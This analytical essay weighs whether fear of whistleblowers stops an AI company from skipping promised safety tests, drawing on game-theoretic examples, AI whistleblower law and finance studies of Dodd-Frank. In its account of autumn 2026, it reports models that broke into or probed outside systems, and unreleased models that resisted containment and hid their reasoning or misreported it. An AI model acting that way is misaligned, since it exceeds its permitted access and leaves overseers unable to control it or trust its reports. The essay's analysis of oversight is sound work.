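Loyalty screening lowers p, the chance that each person discloses. If the company keeps the number of people at twenty but chooses them so that each has a 0.5% chance of disclosing instead of 2%, the expected loss falls to $17m, the same as if it had cut the number to five.

The employees most likely to go to a journalist are probably also the ones most likely to object in a meeting. If managers stop giving them sensitive projects, the head of the safety team will be someone who raises a concern once and then lets it go. Directors who ask whether anybody disagreed will hear, truthfully, that nobody did. The company will choose a discreet person to deal with the external evaluator, and that person will answer the evaluator's questions and volunteer nothing. Mistakes will also take longer to find, because a junior engineer who suspects that a test result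 is wrong has to risk looking foolish to say so. She is less likely to do that after watching a colleague lose a promotion for being difficult.

Managers who feel threatened by their subordinates may accept worse staff in return for safety. *Abuse of Authority and Hierarchical Communication* describes superiors who deliberately recruit unproductive subordinates because they fear that a more capable one will replace them, though this threat differs from insider disclosure.

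Companies can also pay their existing staff for loyalty, and Friebel and Guriev modelled the effects. In their model, a chief executive wants to exaggerate profits, and two division managers each know only whether their own division succeeded. If the chief executive reports that both did, a manager whose division failed knows the report is false. She can threaten to say so, and the chief executive pays her to keep quiet. A manager whose division succeeded gets no such payment, because as far as he knows the report is true. Since managers now receive more money if they fail, both have less reason to work hard. In one invented example, each division's chance of success falls from 50% to 31%.

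Payment for silence doesn't have to look like a bribe. Friebel and Guriev suggest that executives could promote the people who know something, or give staff bonuses and shares whose value depends on the short-term share price. Executives could also supervise managers less closely, since a manager who has been stealing can't easily accuse anyone else. *Shares in return for silence*, published by Human Resources Online, summarises a study which found that companies involved in financial misreporting gave staff more stock options than other companies did. AI companies also pay many employees partly in equity. An employee whose savings depend on the company's value has a reason to stay quiet, even if the company offered equity only to attract good engineers.

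Friebel and Guriev argue that the threat can still deter lying, because a chief executive who has to share the gains with everyone who could expose the lie has less reason to tell it. They expect stronger protection for whistleblowers to make such lies less common but more damaging to the company when they happen, and they call the overall effect unclear. The later version of the paper, *Whistle-Blowing and Incentives in Firms* (2012), keeps the finding that buying silence weakens incentives inside the company.

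Rewards for informants can also lead companies to keep less suitable employees. In *The Impact of Leniency and Whistleblowing Programs on Cartels* (Aubert, Rey and Kovacic, 2005), a company that fixes prices has to pay each employee who knows about it roughly as much as the government offers for reporting it. If the company replaces those employees with better ones, it must pay for the silence of both the people who leave and their successors.

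Suppose ten employees know about a company's price-fixing, replacing them with better staff would be worth $5m, and fixing prices is worth $20m more than competing honestly. If the reward is below $500,000 a person, paying off the ten costs less than $5m, so the company replaces them and goes on fixing prices. If the reward is between $500,000 and $2m, it keeps the ten and goes on fixing prices. Above $2m, their silence costs more than the price-fixing is worth, so the company competes honestly. The staffing problem therefore appears only when the reward is in the middle range, as hiding does in the model of the skipped test. Aubert and colleagues add that even then, the prospect of being stuck with the wrong staff may deter some companies from fixing prices in the first place.

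### Writing less down

Keeping fewer records lowers q, because outsiders are less likely to believe an insider who has no documents. If they acted on only one disclosure in five, the expected loss with twenty people would fall from $60m to $20m.

Businesses have had a lot of practice at limiting the evidence they leave. Sanchirico lists avoiding notes and insisting on talking in person among the ordinary ways of escaping detection. A company that shreds papers to frustrate a particular investigation risks prosecution, but one that routinely destroys old documents with no investigation in view usually doesn't, even if the papers would later have been evidence. He also quotes an association of criminal defence lawyers, which told the US Supreme Court that its members routinely recommend deleting potentially incriminating language from clients' drafts, and presented this as normal, lawful work.

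A safety researcher who joins the AI company in the spring reads in the minutes that the meeting "reviewed evaluation status" and sees no sign that a test is missing. The external evaluator and the directors who weren't at the meeting read the same minutes. Six months later, customers report that the model is helping people break into networks, and the engineers want to know which version the team tested, with what settings, and whether anybody doubted the results. If nobody wrote this down, they have to rely on memory, and the one person who remembers may have left.

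There are limits to this secrecy. Training and testing a model generates logs that someone would have to delete on purpose, and employees may keep their own copies. Aubert and colleagues suggest that price-fixers often keep incriminating notes partly because complicated agreements are hard to remember, and partly because an employee may want proof that he was following orders or something to bargain with when he asks for a raise. Investigators of an Austrian bank cartel found hundreds of documents, some discussing the need to destroy the evidence. The threat of disclosure can therefore lead a worried engineer to save more records even as leaders put less in writing.

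### Promising less

Vaguer commitments lower L, the loss from exposure. A company that promised to test "where appropriate" is hard to catch breaking its word, so fewer customers feel cheated and fewer employees resign. If L falls from $300m to $200m, the expected loss is $40m, and the company skips the test without hiding anything.

The head of the safety team can no longer tell an impatient executive that the company said it would run this test. She has to convince colleagues who are fairly sure the model would pass that the test is appropriate this time. The board can no longer simply ask whether the company ran the tests it said it would. The external evaluator can confirm only that the company did what it considered appropriate, which tells readers very little. Mistakes such as testing the wrong version of the model also become harder to notice, because nobody has said which version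 the team should test.

A company can combine small versions of all four steps. If it tells fifteen people instead of twenty, chooses them so that p is 1.5%, keeps slightly vaguer records so that q is 0.5, and softens its promises so that L is $250m, the expected loss falls from $60m to $25m. An outsider who noticed any one of these changes would struggle to object to it.

### Leaks as a tax on secrecy

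Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, thought this damage was the point of leaking. In a 2006 passage reproduced in History of Information's *Wikileaks Manifesto*, he argued that leaks frighten an organisation's leaders more "the more secretive or unjust" it is, and that the leaders react by cutting internal communication to a minimum. He thought this "secrecy tax" makes an organisation think less clearly, adapt more slowly and gradually lose its hold on power.

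Assange counted the tax as a benefit. Friedman's *Interesting Piece on Assange* quotes the rest of the passage, where Assange reasons that when leaking is easy, secretive or unjust systems suffer far more than open and just ones and can be replaced by more open forms of government. Friedman calls the idea ingenious and says he doesn't know whether it will work.

Assange was thinking of regimes he wanted to fall, and the argument changes when it applies to an AI company. People who worry about AI may be glad if a secretive company slows down, but they don't want it to get worse at noticing that its model is dangerous while it keeps building it. Restrictions on sharing information inside the company could easily hurt safety work first. Engineers who need a piece of code to finish a product will usually get access to it, because everyone notices a missed launch. A safety researcher who wants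 to read another team's results out of general unease has a weaker case, and nobody can measure what the company loses by refusing her.

His theory also assumes that openness and justice go together, so that the tax falls on organisations that deserve it. But an AI company may have decent reasons for keeping secrets, and the tax would fall on it too.

### Why managers want confidentiality

An AI company's most valuable secrets are files that a thief could copy. A rival or foreign government that obtained a model's weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Each additional person with access is another whom a spy could bribe or trick. Test results can be dangerous too, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network is partly instructions for doing it again. Several companies have promised to protect their models from theft, so a manager who restricts access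 to these things may be keeping a safety commitment. An article in Transformer that favours protecting whistleblowers accepts that executives "rightly fear" letting staff release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing, or making their companies unmanageable.

Managers can also argue that good safety work depends on trust. A researcher who writes to her colleagues that an evaluation is worthless probably wants a better one, but in a newspaper the same sentence looks like evidence of a cover-up. If she expects it to end up there, she may write something milder, or nothing, and the company will keep using the worthless evaluation. The company's records would then be less complete, even if it had nothing to hide and its leaders had never asked for secrecy. Replying to Assange, the blog Duck of Minerva argues that discretion has value in good government and that people who want it may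 have nothing to hide. Aubert and colleagues raise a similar worry about rewards for informants, which may lead employees to spend their time looking for evidence and create suspicion that harms cooperation even at innocent companies.

These are good reasons to keep quiet about how a model works and to hold early discussions in private, but much weaker reasons to hide whether a test took place. A thief gains little from learning that the company skipped its cybersecurity test, and the company can protect its weights while telling its board and whole safety team about the omission. So it helps to look at whom a restriction excludes. Security is a plausible reason to keep the weights from the sales department, but it explains very little when the people responsible for safety can't see the list of completed tests. Some cases will remain unclear, because a missing test may reveal a weakness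 that attackers could use, and board members can leak too.

Another difficulty with the argument about trust is that whistleblowers usually complain inside the company first. A Transformer journalist finds that they treat the press as a last resort. A researcher whose blunt memo gets a serious answer has little reason to send it to a reporter, so managers who want frank debate may do better to answer such memos than to restrict who can read them.

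### What secrecy costs the company

Defenders of the disciplining effect can reply that hiding costs far more than $10m. AI companies compete on speed and depend on researchers learning from one another. In the example, launching three weeks earlier is worth $50m, or about $2.4m a day. If compartmentalisation delayed the company's next model by two weeks, because teams repeated each other's work or waited for permission to see results, it would cost about $33m. At roughly that cost, a company facing a 2% threat stops hiding and runs the test. If C rises above about $36m, hiding is not the best choice at any value of p.

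Researchers who want to understand the whole of a project may leave a company that shows them only a quarter of it. At the earlier guess of $5m to replace each one, five resignations would add $25m to the original $10m and push the cost past $33m. Screening for loyalty also means rejecting some excellent people because they argue. Karl Koch, who campaigns for good internal channels for raising concerns, told Transformer that they make staff more satisfied and loyal, which also benefits research. He has reason to rate their benefits highly, but his claim fits what Friebel and Guriev's model predicts about companies that buy silence instead.

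This reply is strongest against company-wide secrecy. Leaders can avoid much of the harm by restricting only the awkward subjects, such as test results and incident reports, and letting the engineers who build the product talk as freely as before. The harm also appears slowly, and a delay to next year's model is hard to trace to a decision about who could read an evaluation, whereas the $50m from Monday's launch is easy to see.

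Automation could weaken the reply further. If AI systems do much of the work of building and testing models, fewer employees will need to know about any one release, and involving fewer will save the company money. AI systems leave logs, but the few people who run the release may control those too. If five people could do the work of twenty at no extra cost, C would be close to zero, and the company would run the test only if each of the five had more than about a 6% chance of disclosing.

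## The case that the threat is too weak to matter at AI companies

At the invented company, running the promised test means giving up $50m, and hiding a skipped one costs $10m. Sceptics think the risk of disclosure is too small to justify either expense, and they don't need extreme numbers to argue this. Suppose ten employees know about the skipped test instead of twenty, each has a 1% chance of disclosing it instead of 2%, outsiders act on 30% of disclosures instead of 60%, and the company then loses $150m instead of $300m. Halving every number cuts the expected loss from $60m to about $4m. That is less than either expense, so the company skips the test and doesn't hide this from its staff.

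### Dangerous but legal

A company has less to fear from exposure if it has broken no law, and much of what worries insiders is legal. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* gives the example of a company that releases a new model even though its own tests show that, with a little coaxing, the model gives extremely effective help to someone making biological weapons. The company would not be fined unless some law forbade the release. An employee who warned the government could also get in trouble for revealing trade secrets, because federal law lets people reveal them in confidence to report a suspected violation of law, but not to report a danger that is legal.

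General warnings about the technology from employees may harm a company even less, because its leaders have already given the same warnings publicly. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Sam Altman quickly agreed. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of alignment research wrote that month that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe.

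Her colleagues may not be surprised either, and staff who learn nothing new from a disclosure have less reason to leave because of it. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit in September 2026, one colleague wrote in a group chat that he had said "what we've all been saying", The Irish Times reported. Half of the company's $300m loss came from staff who would resign or refuse to join after reading the news. Without that half and the $10m in penalties, L falls to $140m and the expected loss to $28m. Coxon's resignation made headlines around the world, and Anthropic still listed its shares on the Nasdaq before the end of November, although nobody knows what price they would have fetched if he had not quit.

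California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, has weakened the argument about legality. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, and it forbids materially false statements about those risks. If the invented company had put its hacking test in its framework, skipping the test would be illegal. But as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, the law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The invented test measures whether the model can help a person break into networks, so the company could leave it out of the framework and promise it elsewhere on its website, where SB 53 may not cover the promise.

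Even when the law applies, it caps the fine at $1m, a fiftieth of what the company gains by launching early. The fact that the conduct is illegal probably matters more than the fine, because it gives employees something definite to report and officials a reason to act.

### Whether anyone would act on a report

With the other numbers unchanged, the company runs the test only if outsiders would believe and act on at least half of all disclosures. An official who hears about the skipped test could easily confirm that there are no results. The company might reply that its engineers were sure the model would pass, or that it had tested a very similar model in the spring. But few governments employ people who can judge whether that is a good excuse.

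Insiders doubt that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), the nonprofit that Karl Koch founded, surveyed employees of the leading AI companies in 2025 or earlier. Ganz and Koch report in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that 100% of respondents were "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would do so.

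Ganz and Koch don't give the number of people who answered, and a unanimous result means little without it. If a quarter of all staff were confident, there would still be about a 6% chance that ten randomly chosen people all lacked confidence. With a hundred people, that would practically never happen. The respondents may not have been typical either. I would treat the result as a sign that doubt is common, without putting a percentage on it. AIWI has since designed a new anonymous survey with Coventry University for employees of six companies. It includes trivia questions that only insiders are likely to be able to answer, to catch impostors.

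The doubts have some basis in law. Under SB 53, an employee can report a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, who has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. Companies report their own safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which LawAI says lacks clear powers to make them change their practices. Both offices could improve, since the attorney general's office has announced that it is hiring an AI expert, and in September 2026 California created a system for certifying independent evaluators, who could help officials check claims.

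Ganz and Koch suggest that American staff who can't find an expert body at home might use the whistleblowing channel that the EU's AI Office opened in November 2025. But SB 53 doesn't protect employees who report a catastrophic risk to foreign regulators, so they would be relying on the channel to keep them anonymous.

An insider's report also has to compete with other AI news for attention. In September 2026 alone, Coxon accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). President Trump called AI safety warnings a "hoax", and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. An editor covering all this might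 give a report of one missing test only a few paragraphs.

There is little sign that people had stopped listening, though. After Coxon's resignation, senators as different as Bernie Sanders and Josh Hawley called for investigations. Companies sometimes respond even when officials don't. AIWI describes the case of Shane Jones, who warned that Microsoft's image generator could produce violent and sexualised pictures. Microsoft never withdrew the product, but it has since updated some safety features. This is a modest result for a well-known case, and companies have less to fear from critics they can satisfy with an update.

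### Whether anyone would speak

Sceptics put p, each person's chance of disclosing, well below 2%. They point out that staff hold valuable equity and that a company can usually dismiss them at will. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2m of equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Few people would do the same. If p is 0.5%, the expected loss is $17m.

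Legal protection could raise p by making it less risky to speak. SB 53 protects any employee who tells the authorities or a manager that the company is violating it. It protects employees who report a danger that breaks no law only if they are "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could mean everyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team, and LawAI expects that a court may have to decide.

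A single incident must also threaten death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1bn of damage, and the employee needs good grounds for believing that it does. LawAI reads the law as protecting such a warning before any harm occurs. An employee deciding whether to risk her job would want to be sure of that, but the law's sponsor, the state senator Scott Wiener, was less definite when a reporter asked him. "I think it would be before or after," he said, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

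SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and outside evaluators. If eight of the twenty people who know about the skipped test are contractors and none of them dares to speak, the expected loss falls from $60m to $39m, and the company skips the test. A company that punishes an employee for a protected report faces a fine of up to $10,000. The employee can also sue for damages, which is a more serious deterrent, but she would have to spend time and money on a case against a very rich opponent.

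Laws outside California are broader but reach fewer of the relevant people. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law. That law covers contractors and protects people who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if the danger is legal. But most of the people who build the leading models work in California. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower protections have covered people who report breaches of the AI Act, according to Longterm Wiki. The EU rules also cover family members. California's don't, although couples in the San Francisco area often both work in AI. But the EU rules would probably do little for an engineer dismissed by a Californian company.

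A federal law would fill many of the gaps. Senator Chuck Grassley's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect employees and contractors across the country who report "substantial and specific" dangers. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed adding almost the same text to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. The act was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and lawmakers were still negotiating the defence bill in early December. If neither route succeeds before the new Congress meets in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

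### Fewer witnesses

Automation can make a skipped test easier to hide, and it may also reduce the number of people who know about it, even if nobody intends it to. The post *AIs as Whistleblowers* argues that as AI systems do more of the research, employees may lose the detailed knowledge they need to recognise misconduct.

One of its examples is a safety evaluation that someone changed to skip three test cases, with the note "remove flaky tests". The change was innocent, because two senior engineers had approved it and better tests had replaced the old ones. If the change had been improper, an employee who read only the final summary would still have seen that the model passed. She would have had nothing to disclose, even if she was willing to speak out and the law protected her well.

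Suppose AI agents run the tests at the invented company, and only two people look closely enough to notice that a test is missing. The expected loss is $7m. Each person would need about a 15% chance of disclosing to deter the company, compared with 1.6% when twenty people know. They would probably also be less likely to disclose, because a company with only two suspects can easily work out who talked. And since nobody set out to restrict information, a worried employee has no policy to object to.

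I think this is the sceptics' best argument about the future, but it describes 2026 less well. Employees still know a great deal about what their companies' models do, including models the public has never seen. AI systems could also report misconduct if companies allowed it.

### Signs that the threat has grown

The events of autumn 2026 suggest that at least some AI company staff will speak out. After Coxon resigned, several current Anthropic colleagues endorsed his concerns. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, posted that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could "kill all humans" within a decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind also voiced their worries in public. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Curi (2026), in *Inside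 the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, counted more than 1,000 signatures from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the petition *Pacing the Frontier*.

These people were giving opinions, mostly without revealing anything about their employers that outsiders didn't know. That takes courage, but much less than handing over evidence of a broken promise. Everyone in a group chat may agree that AI is moving too fast, yet none of them may be willing to tell a regulator about a particular test.

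Two news reports come closer to disclosure. According to Lau and colleagues, the New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI staff had warned executives that nobody was supervising model tests closely enough, and that the executives had dismissed the warning to avoid delaying releases. This closely resembles the situation at the invented company. On 24 November, Mills reported in Axios that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. More than two dozen people had described the internal debates. They said the models had become difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a misleading account of it.

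If all two dozen sources were insiders and fewer than 1,200 people knew about the debates, more than 2% of those who knew talked. But Mills also quotes views from outside the companies, so some sources may not have been staff. The sources were also discussing a worry that many colleagues shared, which makes each of them hard to identify. The twenty people who know about a skipped test are much easier to identify. I take the Axios report as good evidence that leaders can't keep a big internal argument private, and weaker evidence that they can't keep a single decision private.

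AI companies may also now have more to lose by upsetting their staff. Curi describes a shortage of top researchers in which the most sought-after have received pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25m to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also say they helped to move OpenAI towards supporting regulation, though a spokesperson said that the technology's progress ultimately drove its positions. A company that changes its politics to please researchers has reason to worry about what they would do if they learned of a broken safety promise. But the October dismissals showed that OpenAI was still willing to lose some of them.

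The companies' own behaviour also suggests that they don't consider the threat trivial. Transformer reported that one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI campaigned among the company's staff about whistleblower channels. While California was drafting SB 53, AI companies pressed Wiener's team about the publicity and economic harm that could follow from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information, according to Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill. The final version protected far fewer people than the early drafts. Letters and lobbying cost companies of this size little, and some of the worry was about trade secrets. Still, leaders who were sure that nobody would talk would have had little reason to object.

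Outsiders may soon be readier to act as well. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats' planned investigations include AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. An insider's tip is more useful to a committee that can demand documents than to an official who can only write a letter. But Democrats don't yet have the power to carry out these plans, and several committees are already competing over which should handle AI.

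If automation leaves fewer witnesses, those who remain can make up for the loss by being more willing to speak. If only ten people know about the skipped test and each has a 4% chance of disclosing it, the chance that somebody does is 34%, almost the same as with twenty people at 2%. But if the number of witnesses keeps falling, each remaining witness's chance of disclosing has to keep rising. Resignations and open letters come in waves, whereas automation will probably continue after each wave has passed.

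### What a stock-market listing changes

Securities law may cover a broken safety promise that AI law doesn't. Suppose the invented company's share prospectus tells investors that the company tests every model before release. Its leaders may have committed securities fraud if they knew this was false and a reasonable investor would have considered it important. An insider could then report them to the financial regulator, the SEC.

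The SEC also pays for information, awarding 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a successful case, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). If a company paid a $20m penalty, the insider could receive between $2m and $6m, which is at least as much as Kokotajlo put at risk. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would offer no such reward. SEC rules also restrict agreements that would stop employees from reporting securities violations to the agency, and in 2024 lawyers for OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that OpenAI's contracts broke those rules.

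OpenAI was a private company at the time of that complaint, but securities law already applied to its dealings with investors. Listing on a stock exchange extends the law's reach. A listed company has to make regular public statements, which insiders can compare with what they see at work, and many more investors can sue. Its employees also have federal protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 when they report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager or the government.

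It is far from certain that a skipped safety test would count as securities fraud. Courts tend to forgive vague optimism, so "we take safety seriously" is unlikely to be fraud, and lawyers drafting a prospectus will prefer such phrases to a firm promise. The SEC would also have to show that investors cared about the test. If the engineers were right that the model would pass, the company could argue that skipping the test made no difference to its value. The SEC has pursued false claims about AI, settling "AI washing" cases with two investment advisers it accused of misrepresenting their use of AI. But those cases concerned the service that customers were buying, and a false description of a service is easier to prove than a link between a safety test and a share price.

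Rewards are also rare and slow. According to Debevoise, the SEC paid whistleblowers a total of $60m in the 2025 financial year, for all kinds of securities violations. An insider would have to give up a good salary now for a share of a penalty that might never come. Listing on the stock market could also make leaders keener to launch on time, because a three-week delay might push sales into the next quarter and disappoint investors. If that raised G from $50m to $65m, a threat that used to be just strong enough would no longer deter the company.

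Google, Microsoft and Meta have been publicly listed for many years, but most of the thirteen people who signed the 2024 letter demanding a right to warn came from OpenAI, which was not listed. This suggests that securities law alone doesn't make staff speak out. It can't show how much speaking out depends on listing, because OpenAI also attracted people who cared unusually strongly about AI risk. Anthropic's listing offers a better test, because outsiders will be able to compare the company's promises from before and after it had public shareholders.

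## Whether the threat of reporting changes company conduct: evidence from finance and tax

The best measurements of how leaders respond to a rising threat of disclosure come from finance, because the US government raised the threat there on a known date. In August 2011, under the Dodd-Frank Act passed after the 2008 financial crisis, the SEC began paying people whose tips led to successful cases worth more than $1m. After that, an executive thinking about inflating the company's profits had to consider that colleagues could earn a large reward for reporting it.

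Counting detected frauds before and after 2011 would not show whether the programme deterred any. Suppose 100 of 1,000 companies falsify their accounts and the SEC catches 30 of them. The programme then frightens 20 into stopping, and better tips help the SEC catch 40% of the other 80. The number caught rises from 30 to 32, even though the number of companies committing fraud has fallen by a fifth. Researchers therefore need an estimate of fraud that doesn't depend on how many companies are caught. They also need a comparison group, which is hard to find because the programme began for every listed US company at almost the same time.

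### Companies that already faced a similar threat

Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, drew their comparison group from companies whose staff could already earn rewards under state law. The federal False Claims Act of 1863 covers fraud against the government, and since 1986 it has given private people who sue on the government's behalf a substantial share of the money recovered. Many states have copied it, and by 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had versions broad enough to cover financial fraud. State pension funds own shares in listed companies, so a company that deceives its shareholders may also be defrauding a state. An accountant who exposed fraud at an Ohio company could therefore claim a reward from California if a Californian state pension fund owned shares in the company.

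The SEC programme added a second reward at companies like this one, but introduced the first at companies that no such pension fund had invested in. If rewards deter fraud, companies in the second group should improve more after 2011. The table below uses invented numbers, and a higher score means that a company is more likely to be manipulating its accounts.

| | Average score before 2011 | Average score after 2011 | Change |
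|---|---|---|---|
| Companies already under a state law | 0.95 | 0.92 | −0.03 |
| Companies new to whistleblower rewards | 1.00 | 0.80 | −0.20 |

Scores fell in both sets of companies, perhaps because the economy was recovering. The estimated effect of the programme is the extra fall of 0.17 among the companies new to rewards. This estimate is valid only if both sets' scores would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

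Berger and Lee estimate that the programme reduced the probability of fraud by 12% to 22%, depending on the statistical model. Their data cover more than 1,800 companies from 2008 to 2014, according to Chicago Booth, where Berger teaches. They also found a fall of 11.5% when companies first came under the state laws. The fall was larger where the state offered whistleblowers more money. This is some of their most persuasive evidence, because there is no reason to expect a general improvement in accounting to be larger in states with larger rewards.

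The estimate for the SEC programme may be too low, because companies under state laws also came under the federal programme. If the programme made their executives a little more afraid of being reported, the comparison subtracts that effect.

Even so, most fraud seems to have continued. Berger and Lee use an earlier estimate that 11.2% of large listed US companies are committing fraud at any time. A 17% reduction, the middle of their range, means that about 1.9% of companies avoid a fraud they would otherwise have committed, while about 9% still commit one. These figures cover only the added effect of the SEC's rewards. Staff could talk to journalists before 2011, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act already protected them from retaliation. Nobody knows how much fraud the threat of disclosure was preventing before the rewards.

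The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. *Does the Threat of Whistleblowing Reduce Accounting Fraud?* (Lee, 2017), the dissertation that preceded the article, used the same basic comparison and found that fraud fell by 7% under the state laws and 7.3% under the SEC programme. The published estimates are one and a half to three times as large. The dissertation also found that audit fees fell by 4% to 5%, which Lee took as a sign that worried managers had tightened their internal controls and made the auditors' job easier. Chicago Booth reports no significant effect on audit fees in the published study. The evidence that companies committed less fraud is therefore stronger than the evidence for how they reduced it.

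### Did the executives know?

The effect of a disclosure threat depends on what company leaders believe. An executive in Ohio would have feared Californian law only if they knew that a Californian fund held the company's shares and that California might treat misleading shareholders as defrauding the state. Most cases under false claims laws concern health care or defence, and Lee accepts that managers might not have known the rules.

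She expected a stronger effect where pension funds owned more of a company, since its executives would be more likely to notice, but she found no difference. She concludes that the effect depends on whether a company is exposed to the law at all. Alternatively, pension funds may tend to buy companies whose accounts were improving anyway.

This doubt also applies to the SEC result. If the state laws had not worried any executives, the SEC's rewards would have been equally new to every company, and the two groups of companies should have responded alike. They responded differently, so either executives did know about the state laws or the groups differed in some other way.

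Lee has a good test of the second explanation, using eleven states whose false claims laws covered only fraud against Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. These states' pension funds also bought shares, but accountants at the companies they invested in couldn't earn a reward for reporting false accounts. Lee found no change in the probability of fraud at these companies. Her results also held when she allowed for differences between companies, years and individual pension funds. Awareness remains the weakest part of the argument, but this whole pattern would be an odd coincidence without it.

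Lee writes in *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that companies took two to three years on average to respond to the state whistleblower laws. If AI companies responded to California's SB 53 at the same speed, its effect would not be clear until late 2027 or 2028.

### What the F-score measures

These studies estimate the probability of fraud with the F-score, which the accounting researcher Patricia Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. Dechow's team based it on features of company accounts that had accompanied misstatements leading to SEC action. The score rises when a company reports a lot of income that it hasn't yet received in cash, when its customers' unpaid bills and its unsold stock grow quickly, and when much of its value lies in assets that are hard to price. A company that invents customers, for example, accumulates invoices that nobody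 pays. The score also uses changes in cash sales, return on assets, and whether the company has been raising money.

A normal score is about 1. Companies that misstated their accounts averaged 1.9 in the years they did so, and went back to about 1 over the next three years. According to Lee, the score identifies 70% of companies that misstated their accounts.

Scores also climb in the three years before a misstatement. Dechow and colleagues think managers first use up the freedom that accounting rules allow, for instance by being optimistic about which customers will pay, and only then break the rules. A lower average score could therefore mean fewer false accounts, or more cautious accounts from companies that were never going to break the law. Lee thinks whistleblower laws probably produce both. An accountant would struggle to win a reward for reporting legal optimism, but an executive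 who fears a complaint may still choose to be more cautious than the law requires.

Scores might also fall because companies take fewer business risks, rather than because they report more honestly. Lee examined the parts of the score separately and found that changes in revenue and uncollected income accounted for most of the fall. Companies misstate revenue more often than anything else, so this pattern fits deterrence better than a general drop in risk-taking.

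### Aggressive accounting and insider trading

Christine Wiedman and Chunmei Zhu studied listed US companies between 2006 and 2014, and describe the results in *Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. They estimated how much uncollected income and unpaid cost each company would normally report, given its cash flows, sales and equipment, and treated any large departure from that estimate as a sign of aggressive accounting. These departures shrank by about 11% after the Dodd-Frank whistleblower programme began, and a separate estimate of the probability of fraud also fell.

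A fall between 2006 and 2014 could have many causes, including the financial crisis. Wiedman and Zhu therefore compared US companies with Canadian ones and found a significantly larger improvement in the US. They also found no significant fall among American health care companies, where whistleblowers could already earn rewards under the False Claims Act. That comparison is weaker because a change of the same size may not be statistically significant in a smaller group of companies.

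The study also used ratings of how well 224 companies had handled internal complaints before the programme started. Companies with poor systems improved more. At such a company, an accountant who got no answer from her manager could now go to the SEC and be paid for it, so leaders had more to fear. Companies also reported fewer weaknesses in their internal controls after 2011, although these figures come from the companies themselves.

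Raleigh (2020), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, studied a crime that executives commit for their own profit, by trading their company's shares on information the public doesn't have. The SEC finds it very hard to prove because it must show what somebody knew when they traded. Raleigh compared insiders at companies that had lobbied against the whistleblower programme with insiders elsewhere. The lobbying companies had argued that the programme would undermine their internal complaint systems, but earlier research had found those systems weaker than the ones at similar companies.

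After Dodd-Frank, executives and other insiders at the lobbying companies made less money on the shares they bought. Relative to other insiders, their returns fell by an average of 0.06% a day over the 180 days after each purchase, or nearly 11% in total if that holds for every day. The fall was 0.08% a day at lobbying companies with weak internal systems, and there was no significant fall at those with strong systems. In the version that Raleigh (2023) published under the same title, insiders at the more affected companies also became less likely to sell shares just before bad news.

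Companies chose whether to lobby, and those that did may have differed in other ways that affected their insiders' profits. Raleigh got a similar result by identifying affected companies from the stock market's reaction to the programme, a measure that doesn't depend on a decision by the company. In both studies, the response came from companies that had been handling complaints badly.

### Complaints and leaks

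Lee describes a 2017 study by Jaron Wilde, which found that after an employee complained about a company's conduct, the company reduced its financial misreporting and aggressive tax planning relative to similar companies. This is evidence about how leaders behave after exposure, when regulators, auditors and journalists may all be watching, and it can't show what they would have done if nobody had complained. Some of the improvement might also have happened anyway, because misreporting companies are more likely to attract a complaint when they are at their worst, and F-scores tend to return to normal afterwards.

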